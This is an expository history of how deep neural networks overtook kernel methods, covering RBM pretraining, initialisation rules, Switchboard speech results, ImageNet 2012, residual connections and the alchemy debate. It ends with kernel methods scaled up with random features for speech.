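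1. Set the visible units to a training example, and switch each hidden unit on or off at random, with a probability given by a sigmoid of its weighted inputs.
2. Use the hidden units to reconstruct the visible ones, then compute the hidden units again from the reconstruction.
3. Change each weight by a small multiple of the difference between two products, visible unit times hidden unit, the first from the data and the second from the reconstruction.

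Suppose a visible unit and a hidden unit are both on, so the first product is 1. If the reconstruction gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, the second product is 0.2. The weight between them therefore rises by 0.8 times the learning rate, which makes the next reconstruction more likely to resemble the data.

Once the first layer is trained, its hidden outputs become the training data for the second layer, and each later layer is trained the same way. Finally, the user adds an output layer and trains the whole network on labelled examples with backpropagation. The lower layers already hold useful features, so backpropagation only needs to make small corrections.

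A proof shows that each layer the method adds can improve a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to the training data. But Hinton and colleagues point out that the proof does not cover the approximate training procedure used in practice, and that a better model of the data need not contain better features for classifying it.

Layer-by-layer pretraining was also the first remedy that researchers dropped. On TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences, it reduced a six-layer network's error in identifying speech sounds only from 23.4% to 22.4%. By 2012 Hinton and colleagues had concluded that a careful choice of the initial weights saves about as much training time with less effort. They still recommended pretraining when labelled data were scarce. (The pretraining of today's language models is different. It trains all the layers together to predict text.)

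### Choosing the initial weights

Glorot and Bengio worked out how large the initial weights should be. A unit with n inputs zᵢ computes the sum s = Σ wᵢzᵢ. Suppose that the weights are independent, with mean zero and variance Var(w), and that the inputs have mean zero and variance Var(z). The variance of the sum is then

Var(s) = n Var(w) Var(z).

Near zero, tanh has slope 1 and changes s very little, so each layer multiplies the variance by n Var(w). To keep the signal the same size on its way up, we need Var(w) = 1/n. The same argument applies to the derivatives on their way down, except that each unit now sums over its n′ outputs, which requires Var(w) = 1/n′. When the layers differ in width, both conditions can't hold, so Glorot and Bengio compromised:

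Var(w) = 2/(n + n′).

The usual rule had been to draw each weight uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. This gives a variance of 1/(3n), a third of what it should be. Each layer then shrinks the typical signal by a factor of √3, and fifty layers shrink it by a factor of almost a trillion.

In their tanh networks trained from scratch, the measured gain per layer at the start of training was about 0.5 with the old rule and 0.8 with the new one. At those rates, five layers keep about 3% of the signal with the old rule and 33% with the new one. Over fifty layers, even a gain of 0.8 would leave only about a hundred-thousandth of the signal.

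The new rule cut the error of a five-layer tanh network on the shape images from 27.2% to 15.6%. It helped much less on three collections of real images. On MNIST digits, for example, the error fell from 1.76% to 1.64%.

Glorot and Bengio also trained an SVM with a Gaussian kernel on 100,000 of the shape images. Its error rate was 59.5%, compared with 50.5% for a five-layer network trained on the same images. The 15.6% error rate came from a network that received new images throughout training. The network's error was therefore 9 points lower than the SVM's with equal data, and fell another 35 points when it trained on more images than the SVM could have handled. The images were artificial, but this is one of the few comparisons from the period that separates the network's advantage on equal data from the benefit of being able to use more data.

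In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft adapted the rule to rectified linear units, which compute max(0, s). These units set about half the sums to zero, which halves the average squared output, so the weights need twice the variance, 2/n. With 1/n, fifty layers would shrink the signal by a factor of 2²⁵, or about 34 million. The group's 30-layer network trained with the new rule but made no progress with the older one. Careful initialisation is still standard.

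### Speech recognition on Switchboard

Speech recognition was deep networks' first big success on an established industrial problem. In the standard system, a hidden Markov model represented speech as a sequence of short states, each a piece of a speech sound, and a Gaussian mixture model scored how well each moment of the recording fitted each state. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a pretrained network and kept the hidden Markov model.

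They tested it on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. Both systems learned from the same 309 hours of speech. The network had seven hidden layers of 2,048 units each and chose among 9,304 states. The word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. Hinton and colleagues break down the results as follows.

| System | Parameters (millions) | Word error rate |
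|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures, 309 hours | 29.4 | 27.4% |
| Network, one hidden layer, one frame of sound | 43.6 | 29.4% |
| Network, one hidden layer, eleven frames | 45.1 | 25.7% |
| Network, seven hidden layers, eleven frames | 45.1 | 19.6% |
| The same, after relabelling the training data and removing small weights | 15.2 | 18.5% |
| Gaussian mixtures, 2,000 hours, adapted to each speaker | 102.4 | 18.6% |

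The third and fourth systems have the same number of parameters and the same input, so the fall from 25.7% to 19.6% comes from depth and how the deeper network was trained. Pretraining accounts for less than one percentage point of that fall. The final network also matched a system that was trained on more than six times as much speech and processed each recording several times.

The improvement varied between tasks. The error on YouTube videos fell from 52.3% to 47.6%, and on broadcast news only from 18.8% to 17.5%. But the networks made fewer errors on all five large tasks from Microsoft, Google and IBM that Hinton and colleagues reviewed.

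The networks succeeded because they learned more from each hour of speech, not because they were easier to train. Gaussian mixtures were easy to train on many computers at once, whereas SGD was not, and Hinton and colleagues called this the networks' biggest disadvantage. Gaussian mixtures were not kernel machines and had no guarantee of finding a global optimum, so switching to networks did not mean giving up that guarantee.

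Error rates continued to fall quickly. The seven-layer network had a word error rate of 16.1% on another Switchboard test set, and IBM's Saon, Kuo and colleagues later reached 8.0% on the same set. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) measured an error rate of 5.9% for professional transcribers and reported that Microsoft's system had matched them.

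### Rectified units, graphics processors and dropout

Computer vision researchers were harder to convince. Jitendra Malik, a self-described sceptic, recalled in Communications of the ACM that the field regarded MNIST as a toy dataset and expected hand-designed features to stay ahead. He told Hinton that only results on real-world images would change people's minds. Hinton's tools for getting such results included rectified linear units, graphics processors and dropout.

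A rectified linear unit has a slope of 1 for any positive input, so σ no longer shrinks the derivative on paths through active units. The weights can still shrink it, which is why initialisation matters. The drawback is that a unit stops learning if it outputs zero for every training example, as on the plateau in the earlier one-unit example. In a wide network, enough other units remain active for training to continue. Alex Krizhevsky, Hinton's student, found that a small convolutional network reached a given training error six times faster with rectified units than with tanh. Rectified units and their smoother variants are still standard.

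Graphics processors sped up neural networks without changing the mathematics. They were built for video games and perform the same operation on many numbers at once, which suits network layers because they are mostly matrix multiplication. Hinton and colleagues put the speedup at between ten and a hundred times. Researchers who used kernel methods had graphics processors too. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that a team from Amsterdam won the 2011 ImageNet contest for locating objects in images, using a nonlinear kernel SVM trained on a graphics processor.

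Dropout reduces overfitting. For each training example, it switches off each hidden unit in a layer with probability ½, so no unit can depend on another particular unit being present. At prediction time, the network uses all the units and halves their outputs to compensate. The result approximates an average over a huge number of smaller networks that share weights. By 2017 Malik considered dropout no longer so crucial. Developers of large language models often leave it out because they train on most of their text only once.

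### ImageNet 2012

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. Its annual contest used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories, for training. A system could make five guesses per test image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the 2012 contest with the network now known as AlexNet. It had five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million weights, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5. It took raw pixels as input and trained in about a week on two graphics cards, without layer-by-layer pretraining.

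In the official ImageNet results for 2012, the Toronto team had an error of 15.3% and the runner-up, a group from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%. The figures are not quite comparable, because Toronto's best entry used extra training images. Its entry that used only the supplied images had an error of 16.4%. Both Toronto entries averaged the predictions of several networks. A single network had an error of about 18% on held-out images, still far below the runner-up's.

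The losing teams in the classification contest used these methods:

| Team | Features | Classifier | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | Fisher vectors | linear, trained online | 26.2% |
| Oxford | Fisher vectors | linear SVMs, trained with Pegasos | 27.0% |
| Xerox and INRIA | Fisher vectors | linear SVMs | 27.1% |
| Amsterdam | finely coded colour descriptors | SVMs, kernel not stated | 29.6% |
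| INRIA and Xerox, second team | Fisher vectors | nearest class average, with a learned distance | 34.5% |

To summarise an image as a Fisher vector, software first describes thousands of small patches by hand-designed measurements, such as the directions of their edges. A Gaussian mixture, fitted beforehand to patches from many images, represents typical patches. The Fisher vector records how the mixture's means and variances would have to change to fit this image better. The Tokyo team used 64 measurements per patch, 256 Gaussians and 8 regions of the image, which gives 64 × 2 × 256 × 8 = 262,144 numbers.

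So most of the leading systems had already dropped nonlinear kernels before AlexNet. The winners of the 2010 and 2011 classification contests had also used linear SVMs. Kernel ideas survived in a weaker form, because the inner product of two Fisher vectors is a kernel. As with random features, computing the features explicitly let people use a fast linear method. In a separate 2012 contest on dog breeds, a team from Jena used explicit features to approximate a nonlinear kernel and finished last of three.

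Researchers had abandoned nonlinear kernels for large image datasets because they took too long to compute. In *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010) estimated the time needed to train classifiers for 10,184 categories on 4.5 million images. Linear SVMs would take just over a year on one processor. An exact SVM with a popular nonlinear kernel would take more than 100 years, and an approximation to it would take six years. Harada, a member of the Tokyo team, wrote the survey *Trend and Theory in Large-Scale Object and Scene Recognition* (2012) a few months before the 2012 contest. He noted that researchers commonly used linear classifiers to keep their systems scalable.

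But even the linear classifiers that AlexNet beat needed a lot of computing. Gunji, Higuchi and colleagues (2012), in *Scalable Multiclass Object Categorization with Fisher Based Features*, reported that the Tokyo system took about two weeks, including one week to extract the features on 124 processor cores. The team then compressed each feature to a single bit on average, which still left about 39 GB for each of its four types of measurement.

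The ten-point gap in 2012 shows that features learned from 1.2 million images were better than the best hand-designed ones. Nobody could enter a nonlinear kernel machine trained on the same images in the competition, so the gap does not show that a network beats one.

### AlexNet and an exact kernel method

How far out of reach was an exact kernel method? One prediction by AlexNet takes about 0.72 billion multiplications and as many additions, or 1.4 billion operations. A training step takes about three times as many, because the backward pass requires roughly twice the work of the forward pass. Krizhevsky and his co-authors went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times, so training one network took

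1.44 × 10⁹ × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations.

This is consistent with the hardware. Each of the two cards could perform at most about 1.6 trillion operations per second. Together they could perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in six days, so training used a little under a third of their capacity.

Kernel ridge regression on the same images requires about n³/3 operations, or 5.8 × 10¹⁷. Having 1,000 categories adds less than 1% to this, because the step that takes the most computation is the same for all of them. Computing the kernel matrix from raw pixels adds about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations.

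| | One AlexNet | Exact kernel ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to train | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 5.8 × 10¹⁷, plus 2 × 10¹⁷ to fill the matrix |
| Memory | two cards with 3 GB each | 5.8 TB for the matrix |
| Operations per prediction | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 3.6 × 10¹¹ |
| Training on twice as many images | twice the operations, same memory | eight times the operations to solve, four times the memory |

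The two methods needed about the same amount of arithmetic to train. Training the five networks that the Toronto team averaged for its 16.4% entry took as many operations as four exact kernel solutions. Memory was the obstacle for the kernel method, whose matrix would have filled about 1,900 of Krizhevsky's graphics cards at 4 bytes per element.

The comparison favours the kernel method because it leaves out the shifted crops and mirror images that Krizhevsky also trained on, which gave about 2,000 versions of each photograph. SGD needed almost no extra computing resources to use them, but an exact kernel method would have had to add every version to its matrix. However, we can't tell from operation counts how accurate the kernel method would have been with enough memory.

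### Batch normalisation and residual connections

In 2013, the vast majority of ImageNet entries used deep convolutional networks. The winning top-5 errors, taken from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), were:

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | linear SVM | 28.2% |
| 2011 | linear SVM | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
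| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |

A trained person gets about 5% on this task. Computation grew along with accuracy. The computation behind leading results doubled about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards, according to an OpenAI chart that Dotan and Milli (2020) reproduce in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*.

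Networks also became deeper, and good initial weights were no longer enough. Training changes the weights, so the gains drift. In 2015, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced batch normalisation to control the scale throughout training. For each unit, it takes the sums s across the current batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Two trainable numbers then set a new scale and offset. If all the weights into a unit halve, the sums and their standard deviation also halve, and the result stays the same. A shrinkage of 0.5 per layer therefore can't build up through the network.

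Using batch normalisation, Ioffe and Szegedy matched the accuracy of an existing ImageNet network in a fourteenth of the training steps. They believed that the method worked by keeping each layer's inputs stable while the layers below changed. Later experiments cast doubt on this, and researchers still do not agree on why it works. It has also proved replaceable. Transformers normalise across the units for a single example instead of across a batch, and in 2021 researchers at DeepMind trained leading image networks without either kind of normalisation.

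Kaiming He and colleagues found in 2015 that a plain 34-layer network had a higher error on ImageNet than an 18-layer one. Overfitting could not explain the gap, because the error was higher on the training data itself. Vanishing gradients also seemed an unlikely cause, since both networks used batch normalisation. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one by copying its 18 layers and using the other 16 to pass their input on unchanged, but SGD did not find a solution that good.

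Their solution was to make passing the input on the default. A residual block computes

output = x + F(x),

where F is usually two or three ordinary layers. If F is zero, the block copies its input. The derivative also improves. In one dimension, each block multiplies it by 1 + F′ instead of F′. If F′ is 0.01 in each of 50 blocks, the product is 1.6, whereas without the added x it would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The LSTM, which Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, had used the same trick across time, with a memory cell that carries its old value forward by addition.

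Increasing the depth of a plain network from 18 to 34 layers raised its error for a single guess from 27.9% to 28.5%, but with residual connections the same change lowered the error from 27.9% to 25.0%. The contest winner, ResNet, combined networks of up to 152 layers. Residual connections have lasted better than most of the other remedies, and nearly all large networks now use them, including transformers.

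### Local minima and saddle points

Malik recalls that after the 2012 result, people at the ImageNet workshop still asked what guaranteed that SGD would find a good minimum. The proofs that training is NP-hard in the worst case still held, but two sets of experiments suggested that bad local minima were less of a problem than people had feared.

Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued in 2014 that most points where the gradient is zero are saddle points. At a local minimum, the loss must curve upwards in every direction. If each of d independent directions were equally likely to curve up or down, the chance of this would be 2⁻ᵈ, which for only 100 weights is less than one in 10³⁰. On the random surfaces studied in statistical physics, local minima also tend to lie near the bottom, so a point with a high loss nearly always has some direction leading down.

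To test this, Dauphin's group trained small networks on reduced versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs. They searched for points with zero gradient and measured the curvature there. The higher the training error, the larger the share of directions that curved downwards, as the theory predicted. But measuring the curvature in every direction is practical only for small networks, and the search could find only some of these points. Real losses are also not random surfaces. A saddle can still delay training for a long time, even if it doesn't stop it.

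In 2015, Ian Goodfellow, Oriol Vinyals and Andrew Saxe presented a simpler test. They trained a network, drew a straight line from its initial weights to its final ones, and computed the loss along the line. For several modern networks, the loss fell smoothly all the way.

This result supports only limited conclusions, because one can draw the line only after training has succeeded, and it covers one direction out of millions. In the earlier network with a single hidden unit, the loss also never rises between the starting point and the solution, yet gradient descent never moves. In 2021 James Lucas and colleagues also found networks that trained well even though the loss rose along part of the line.

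Neither experiment shows that SGD finds the best solution. Glorot and Bengio's badly initialised networks settled at clearly worse solutions, and the plain 34-layer network missed a better solution that must have existed. The remedies made such failures rarer by changing the network and its starting point, much as Blum and Rivest had suggested in 1988. By 2017 Malik found the practical evidence for SGD "quite compelling". There was still no convincing proof, but he was content to leave the explanation to theorists.

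## Researchers accept methods without proofs, 2004 to 2020

Malik could leave the explanation to theorists because researchers in his field had changed their standards of evidence. A few years earlier, accurate results from a neural network were often not enough to get a paper into a leading conference. Most accounts of that period come from neural network researchers who later won the argument, so records made at the time are especially valuable.

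### Rejected papers and unofficial workshops

In a 2003 paper on handwriting, *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote that neural networks had fallen out of favour in research over the previous five years. They reported that the organisers of NIPS had pointed out in 2000 that having "neural networks" in a submission's title correlated negatively with acceptance, while support vector machines and Bayesian networks correlated positively. Platt was unlikely to be biased against SVMs, since he had invented the SMO algorithm for training them. But the paper gives no figures, and the correlation could mean either that reviewers were prejudiced or that the submissions on networks were worse.

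Networks were still competitive on MNIST, at least. Simard and colleagues trained a simple convolutional network to an error rate of 0.4%, the lowest they knew of, compared with 0.6% for the best SVM. Unlike the SVM, the network also learned from digits distorted to imitate the wobble of a hand. When the network used only simpler distortions such as shifts and rotations, as the SVM did, its error rate was also 0.6%. Simard and colleagues thought research on networks had slowed because people believed that training them required "arcane black magic".

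In *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, Hinton recalled three later rejections. NIPS turned down one of his own papers, and a friend on the programme committee told him it had already accepted one on deep learning and could hardly take two. In about 2009 Bengio submitted a paper to ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and a reviewer said that neural networks had no place there. CVPR, the main computer vision conference, rejected a paper from LeCun's group that had beaten the best existing results. One reviewer objected that it revealed nothing about vision because the system had learned everything.

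The CVPR story is probably about a paper on labelling every pixel in a scene, which LeCun actually withdrew. In early 2012 he wrote to one of the organisers that the scores were too low and the reviews too poor to be worth answering, and the letter soon circulated online. The method was faster than its competitors and more accurate on three standard datasets, but the reviewers had counted its lack of hand-designed features against it. LeCun said he would stop submitting to vision conferences, and the paper appeared at ICML that summer.

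In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a small group led by Hinton. In 2007 the NIPS organisers rejected a proposed workshop on deep learning, so the researchers held an unofficial one alongside the conference. By 2019, according to Dotan and Milli, ICML had at least seven official workshops on deep learning.

But conferences never shut networks out completely. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists network papers by Hinton and co-authors at both ICML and CVPR in 2011 and 2012. In June 2012, more than three months before the ImageNet result, Fergus, Lee and colleagues (2012) taught a full-day tutorial called *Deep Learning Methods for Vision* at CVPR, the conference LeCun had just given up on. The sceptics also had some grounds for doubt. In slides for a panel in about 2008, *The Future of Image Recognition*, LeCun conceded that learned features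 had not worked as well for objects as for handwriting.

### Counting citations

*Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) measured the rise of neural networks from publication records instead of people's memories. In February 2018, the researchers searched the Web of Science, a database of academic literature, for two groups of terms. Terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning" returned 106,278 publications, which they called connectionist. Terms such as "expert system" and "theorem prover" returned 65,522 on symbolic AI, the tradition of programming explicit rules. For each period, they counted the cited publications in each group, adjusted for the size of the database, and calculated the ratio between the two counts.

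By this measure, networks led in the earliest years, symbolic AI led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and networks have clearly led since the mid-1990s. That seems to contradict Simard and colleagues, who said networks fell out of favour in the late 1990s.

The two findings are compatible because the citation study had no search terms for SVMs or kernels, so it did not compare networks with kernel methods. The database also covers engineering and the natural sciences, where people could keep using networks regardless of what researchers at NIPS preferred. In a separate map of the authors most often cited in publications about artificial intelligence, Vapnik appears in the same cluster as Hinton and LeCun. The symbolic search included "minimax", presumably to find game-playing programs, so it would also have picked up a paper on the minimax rate of kernel ridge regression. The study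 is good evidence that learning overtook hand-written rules, but it doesn't show when networks overtook kernels.

The French version, *La revanche des neurones*, also draws on interviews with three French computer scientists. One of them described the workshop in October 2012 where Krizhevsky presented AlexNet. This person said that vision researchers believed they should be able to explain why each part of their system was there, and that a black box with 100 million parameters had just wiped out ten years of careful design. The interview took place more than five years later and some details are wrong (AlexNet had 60 million weights), but the account matches Malik's memory of sceptical questions at the workshop.

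Hinton says that the leaders of the field all switched to neural networks within a year. Feigin (2015), in *Reflections on CVPR 2015*, had the impression that at least 75% of the papers at the conference used neural networks or were about them.

### The alchemy speech

In December 2017, Rahimi and Recht received an award at NIPS for their paper on random features. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy, because researchers relied on methods that worked but that nobody understood. He thought gradient descent was often at fault when a network failed to train, though people tended to blame themselves.

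His example was a network with two linear layers. For an input x, it predicts W₁W₂x, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, and the correct output is Ax for some fixed matrix A. Any weights with W₁W₂ = A give zero error. Gradient descent reduced the loss quickly at first and then very slowly, although it had not reached a local minimum and the data had no noise. The Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, which also uses an estimate of the curvature, solved the problem in a few hundred steps.

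Gradient descent slows down because A has a very large condition number, which is the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. We can see the effect in a simplified version. Suppose that A, W₁ and W₂ are all diagonal, and that the inputs are independent and have the same scale. The problem then splits into a separate one for each singular value s, with one weight from each layer and the loss

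½(s − pq)².

If p and q start equal, they stay equal, and each step multiplies both by 1 + η(s − pq), where η is the learning rate. Suppose p and q start at 0.1, so that their product is 0.01, and η is 0.1. If s is 1, the first step increases the product by about a fifth, and the product reaches 0.99 after about 50 steps. If s is 0.00001, the product has to shrink, but the first step reduces it by only 0.2%. Later steps reduce it by even less, because the correction shrinks as the product approaches s. The product takes about 350,000 steps to get within a factor of two of s.

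With a single layer, gradient descent would learn large and small singular values equally fast, because the loss, ½(s − w)², has the same curvature for every s. Splitting the matrix into two layers makes training much slower without letting the network compute anything new.

The slow part may not matter for prediction. In the simplified version, the small singular value contributes only 0.00005 to the loss at the start, compared with 0.49 for the large one. By Bottou and Bousquet's argument, an error that small is worth removing only if the other errors are small too. The example shows that gradient descent can stall for reasons unrelated to local minima, but it doesn't show that this harms practical networks.

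LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics, because theorists don't study a complicated phenomenon until it has practical importance. He also thought the criticism was dangerous, because the same attitude had led the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years. Neural networks had worked, but their losses were non-convex and nobody could guarantee convergence. He compared choosing methods for their proofs to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

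In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht replied that rigour, to them, meant better experiments more than additional theorems. They wanted researchers to test explanations with simple controlled experiments, as physicists do, instead of trying things until a benchmark score improved. They did not want invention to slow down.

They also revised some of their evidence. A colleague had said that the condition number of A, 10²⁰, seemed high, so they reduced it to 10⁵ and found similar behaviour. In another example from the speech, a change in rounding had ruined a network's training, but the cause turned out to be a software bug. The rounding had changed a setting of Adam, a popular variant of SGD, from 0.999 to 1, which made the program divide by zero.

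Rahimi and Recht argued that gradient descent works so well partly because practitioners adjust a network's design until gradient descent can train it, and so keep the designs that suit it. A better optimiser can then reduce the training error faster and still give a worse error on new data. If they are right, we should not expect gradient descent to work as well on networks that people have not tuned in this way.

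*Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a post on a blog about theoretical computer science, partly agreed with LeCun. Jack Edmonds, who helped define polynomial time, had warned in that same work against letting a rigid criterion hold back practical algorithms. But the post also argued that starting with what is easiest to analyze is sensible for someone who wants to understand the subject and not just find a solution.

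### Were networks abandoned for lack of proofs?

LeCun's account of the history is only partly convincing. Reviewers did resist networks, but none of the objections Hinton recalled was about a missing proof. Simard and colleagues blamed networks' reputation for black magic. SVMs also had practical advantages, and the proofs probably made choosing them easier to defend. Hinton shares LeCun's impatience with theory and advised people in his Turing lecture to "beware of mathematicians bearing theorems". Yet he believes that increased computing power was the deciding factor in the networks' eventual success.

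Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group in Switzerland had worked on networks throughout, denies that anyone abandoned them. In 2015 LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote in *Nature* that mainstream researchers in vision and machine learning had largely abandoned convolutional networks until the ImageNet contest of 2012. Schmidhuber called this misleading in his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*. In 2011, his group's convolutional networks, trained on graphics processors, had won a contest for recognising traffic signs. They made half as many errors as people and a third as many as the next best system, which LeCun had helped develop.

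The two sides claiming credit for the revival disagree less than they suggest. Several groups kept improving networks and companies kept using them, but most vision researchers did not adopt them. Dotan and Milli note that Schmidhuber's group won four vision contests with networks between May 2011 and September 2012, yet the Toronto team's network was the only one entered in the ImageNet contest at the end of that September.

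### Why ImageNet counted for more than earlier contests

Dotan and Milli use this puzzle to argue that the rise of deep learning changed the tests researchers used as well as which method did best on them. A contest can change a field only if people believe success in it will carry over to other problems. ImageNet's better-established predecessor, PASCAL VOC, had 19,737 images in 20 categories in 2010, while ImageNet had about 1.46 million in 1,000. When the ImageNet team first described its database in 2009, sceptics asked why anyone would try to recognise thousands of kinds of object before they could recognise even one well. After 2012 many researchers took it for granted that progress would come from larger datasets and more computing power.

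According to Dotan and Milli, networks do best on huge datasets, while SVMs and other methods can often do better with less data. Judging methods only by their accuracy on huge datasets therefore favours networks from the start. It also has political consequences, because it benefits companies that can afford the data and hardware, and gives little weight to privacy and energy use. A researcher who cared more about privacy and energy use could reasonably have chosen a different test.

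The argument explains why the change reinforced itself better than it explains how the change began. ImageNet's organisers did not design it for networks, and networks had already beaten the older system on Switchboard, an established speech test, without using more data.

Networks later won on PASCAL VOC too. In 2014 Ross Girshick and colleagues used a network to compute features and linear SVMs to classify them, and improved the best score for locating objects in the 2012 images by more than 30% in relative terms. PASCAL VOC was too small to train the network on its own, so they first trained it on the newer, larger ImageNet.

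### Test scores in place of proofs

Some statisticians had begun to judge methods by their predictions well before 2012. In 2001 Leo Breiman of Berkeley described two cultures in his field. He estimated that 98% of statisticians assumed a model of how nature had produced the data and drew conclusions from that model. The rest treated nature's mechanism as unknown and judged an algorithm by how well it predicted new cases. Breiman urged the majority to learn from this smaller group.

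In an essay first presented in 2015, David Donoho of Stanford argued that contests had made the predictive culture so productive. He described what the linguist Mark Liberman calls the common task framework, in which competitors get the same training data and a referee scores their entries on test data they can't see. American funding agencies had used this system for speech recognition and translation since the 1980s, and the Netflix Prize later followed the same pattern.

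A hidden test set can provide some of the guarantees that used to come from theory. The bound given earlier for a learner choosing among M fixed rules also applies to test scores, if the competitors finish their entries before seeing the test data. ImageNet had 100,000 test images in 2012. With 95% probability, a single entry's true error rate is within 0.4 percentage points of its error rate on the test set. For a thousand entries, the margin that covers all of them with the same probability is 0.7 points. This guarantee doesn't depend on the training method, so it also holds for entries trained with a non-convex loss.

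A guarantee based on test-set error is narrower than the guarantees for kernel methods in two ways. It applies to one trained function rather than a method, so it doesn't cover the same network trained on other data. It also holds only for new images from the same source as the test images. But for someone choosing between two finished systems, it is often much tighter than a margin bound, and the ten-point gap in 2012 was far too large to be due to sampling error.

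Contests therefore help to explain how researchers could so quickly accept a method without proofs, but not why that method was the neural network. Breiman also counted SVMs among the predictive methods, and neural networks had no clear lead in the Bell Labs comparisons or the Netflix Prize.

### Hardware and computation

In 2020 Sara Hooker, then at Google, introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Deep networks were one of her main examples. Researchers had most of the necessary ideas by the end of the 1980s, but the networks became practical only when people adapted graphics processors to train them.

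This can't be the full explanation, because kernel methods could use graphics processors too. But the comparison with AlexNet strengthens Hooker's argument. The graphics cards of 2012 could do a lot of arithmetic but had very little memory, which suited SGD far better than an exact kernel method.

Software probably mattered more after 2012 than before. Dotan and Milli point out that Google and Facebook developed TensorFlow and PyTorch, which compute the derivatives for backpropagation automatically, and that Nvidia began to advertise processors specifically for training networks. These products made networks easier to use and more attractive relative to the alternatives. But Google released TensorFlow in 2015 and Facebook released PyTorch in 2017, by which time most vision researchers had already switched to networks.

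Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued more generally in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that could use more computation had eventually beaten methods that relied on human knowledge of the problem. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Sutton's rule fits the defeat of Fisher vectors, which depended on hand-designed measurements. It fits the defeat of kernels less well, because an SVM with a Gaussian kernel contains less knowledge about images than a convolutional network such as LeNet. The rule works for kernels only if we compare how much each method gains from extra computation, since exact kernel methods gain far less than neural networks trained with SGD. Approximations such as random features and FALKON reduce this disadvantage. If the ability to use more computation is what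 matters, a kernel method that scales nearly as well as SGD should be nearly as accurate as a neural network.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Historians have done little to test these accounts. In *The Missing Interdiscipline*, a review from March 2025 or later, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog examined more than 40 works on the history of machine learning and found that many were written by practitioners from their own experience, often with an agenda. They class Breiman's and Hooker's papers as reflections, a type of work that often appears without peer review. They write that quantitative studies, such as the one by Cardon and colleagues, can identify trends but usually can't explain them. Historians and sociologists are less partisan but tend to leave out technical questions.

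Old conference reviews would be the best test of LeCun's claim. A historian could compare submissions on networks and kernels that reported similar results and count how often reviewers asked for a proof. The published proceedings are not enough because they leave out rejected papers.

A better citation study would include kernel methods and cover only machine-learning and vision conferences. It could also follow individual authors. Hinton's account implies that established researchers changed their minds. But the field was also growing quickly. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog cite figures showing that submissions to machine-learning journals and conferences more than quadrupled between 2011 and 2021, as did acceptances. The standards may have changed largely because newcomers had never learned the old ones. If so, authors who had published on SVMs would have switched slowly or not at all,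 while first-time authors would have started with networks.

Comparing when different fields switched to neural networks would also help test these explanations. If hardware was decisive, each field should have switched soon after its researchers got graphics processors, whatever the size of its datasets. If Dotan and Milli are right, the switch should have followed the arrival of a large benchmark, and networks should look much less impressive when tested on a range of dataset sizes chosen in advance.

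Researchers would have to train kernel methods and neural networks on the same large datasets to learn how accurate the kernel methods would have been with enough memory and computing time, because this can't be determined from archives.

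## Kernels run at the scale of networks, 2014 to 2026

From 2014 onwards, several groups trained kernel methods and neural networks on the same large datasets to test a common belief about why kernel methods had become unpopular. *Doubly stochastic large scale kernel learning with the empirical kernel map* (Steenbergen, Schelter and Biessmann, 2016) states a typical version of this belief, that the size of the kernel matrix was the cause. It also says that many researchers wondered what kernels could do with as much data as networks get.

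### Speech recognition with random features

Speech was a good place to start because fully connected networks, which have no built-in knowledge of sound, had already done well there. *How to Scale Up Kernel Methods* (Lu, May and colleagues, 2016, first posted in 2014) used random cosine features to assign short frames of sound to one of 1,000 states. The training data was about 20 hours each of Cantonese (7.5 million frames) and Bengali (7.7 million). An exact kernel matrix for the Cantonese frames would take up about 450 TB.

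On Cantonese, the best kernel model got 65.7% of the characters wrong and the best network 66.3%. On Bengali, the kernel model got 70.0% of the words wrong and the network 69.5%. These were hard tasks with little training speech, so neither method produced a usable transcript.

Training times were also similar. On one Tesla K20m graphics processor, a kernel model with 25,000 random features took at most five hours on the Bengali data. A network with four hidden layers took a little under five hours, plus 12 hours of layer-by-layer pretraining. The kernel model had far fewer settings to tune.

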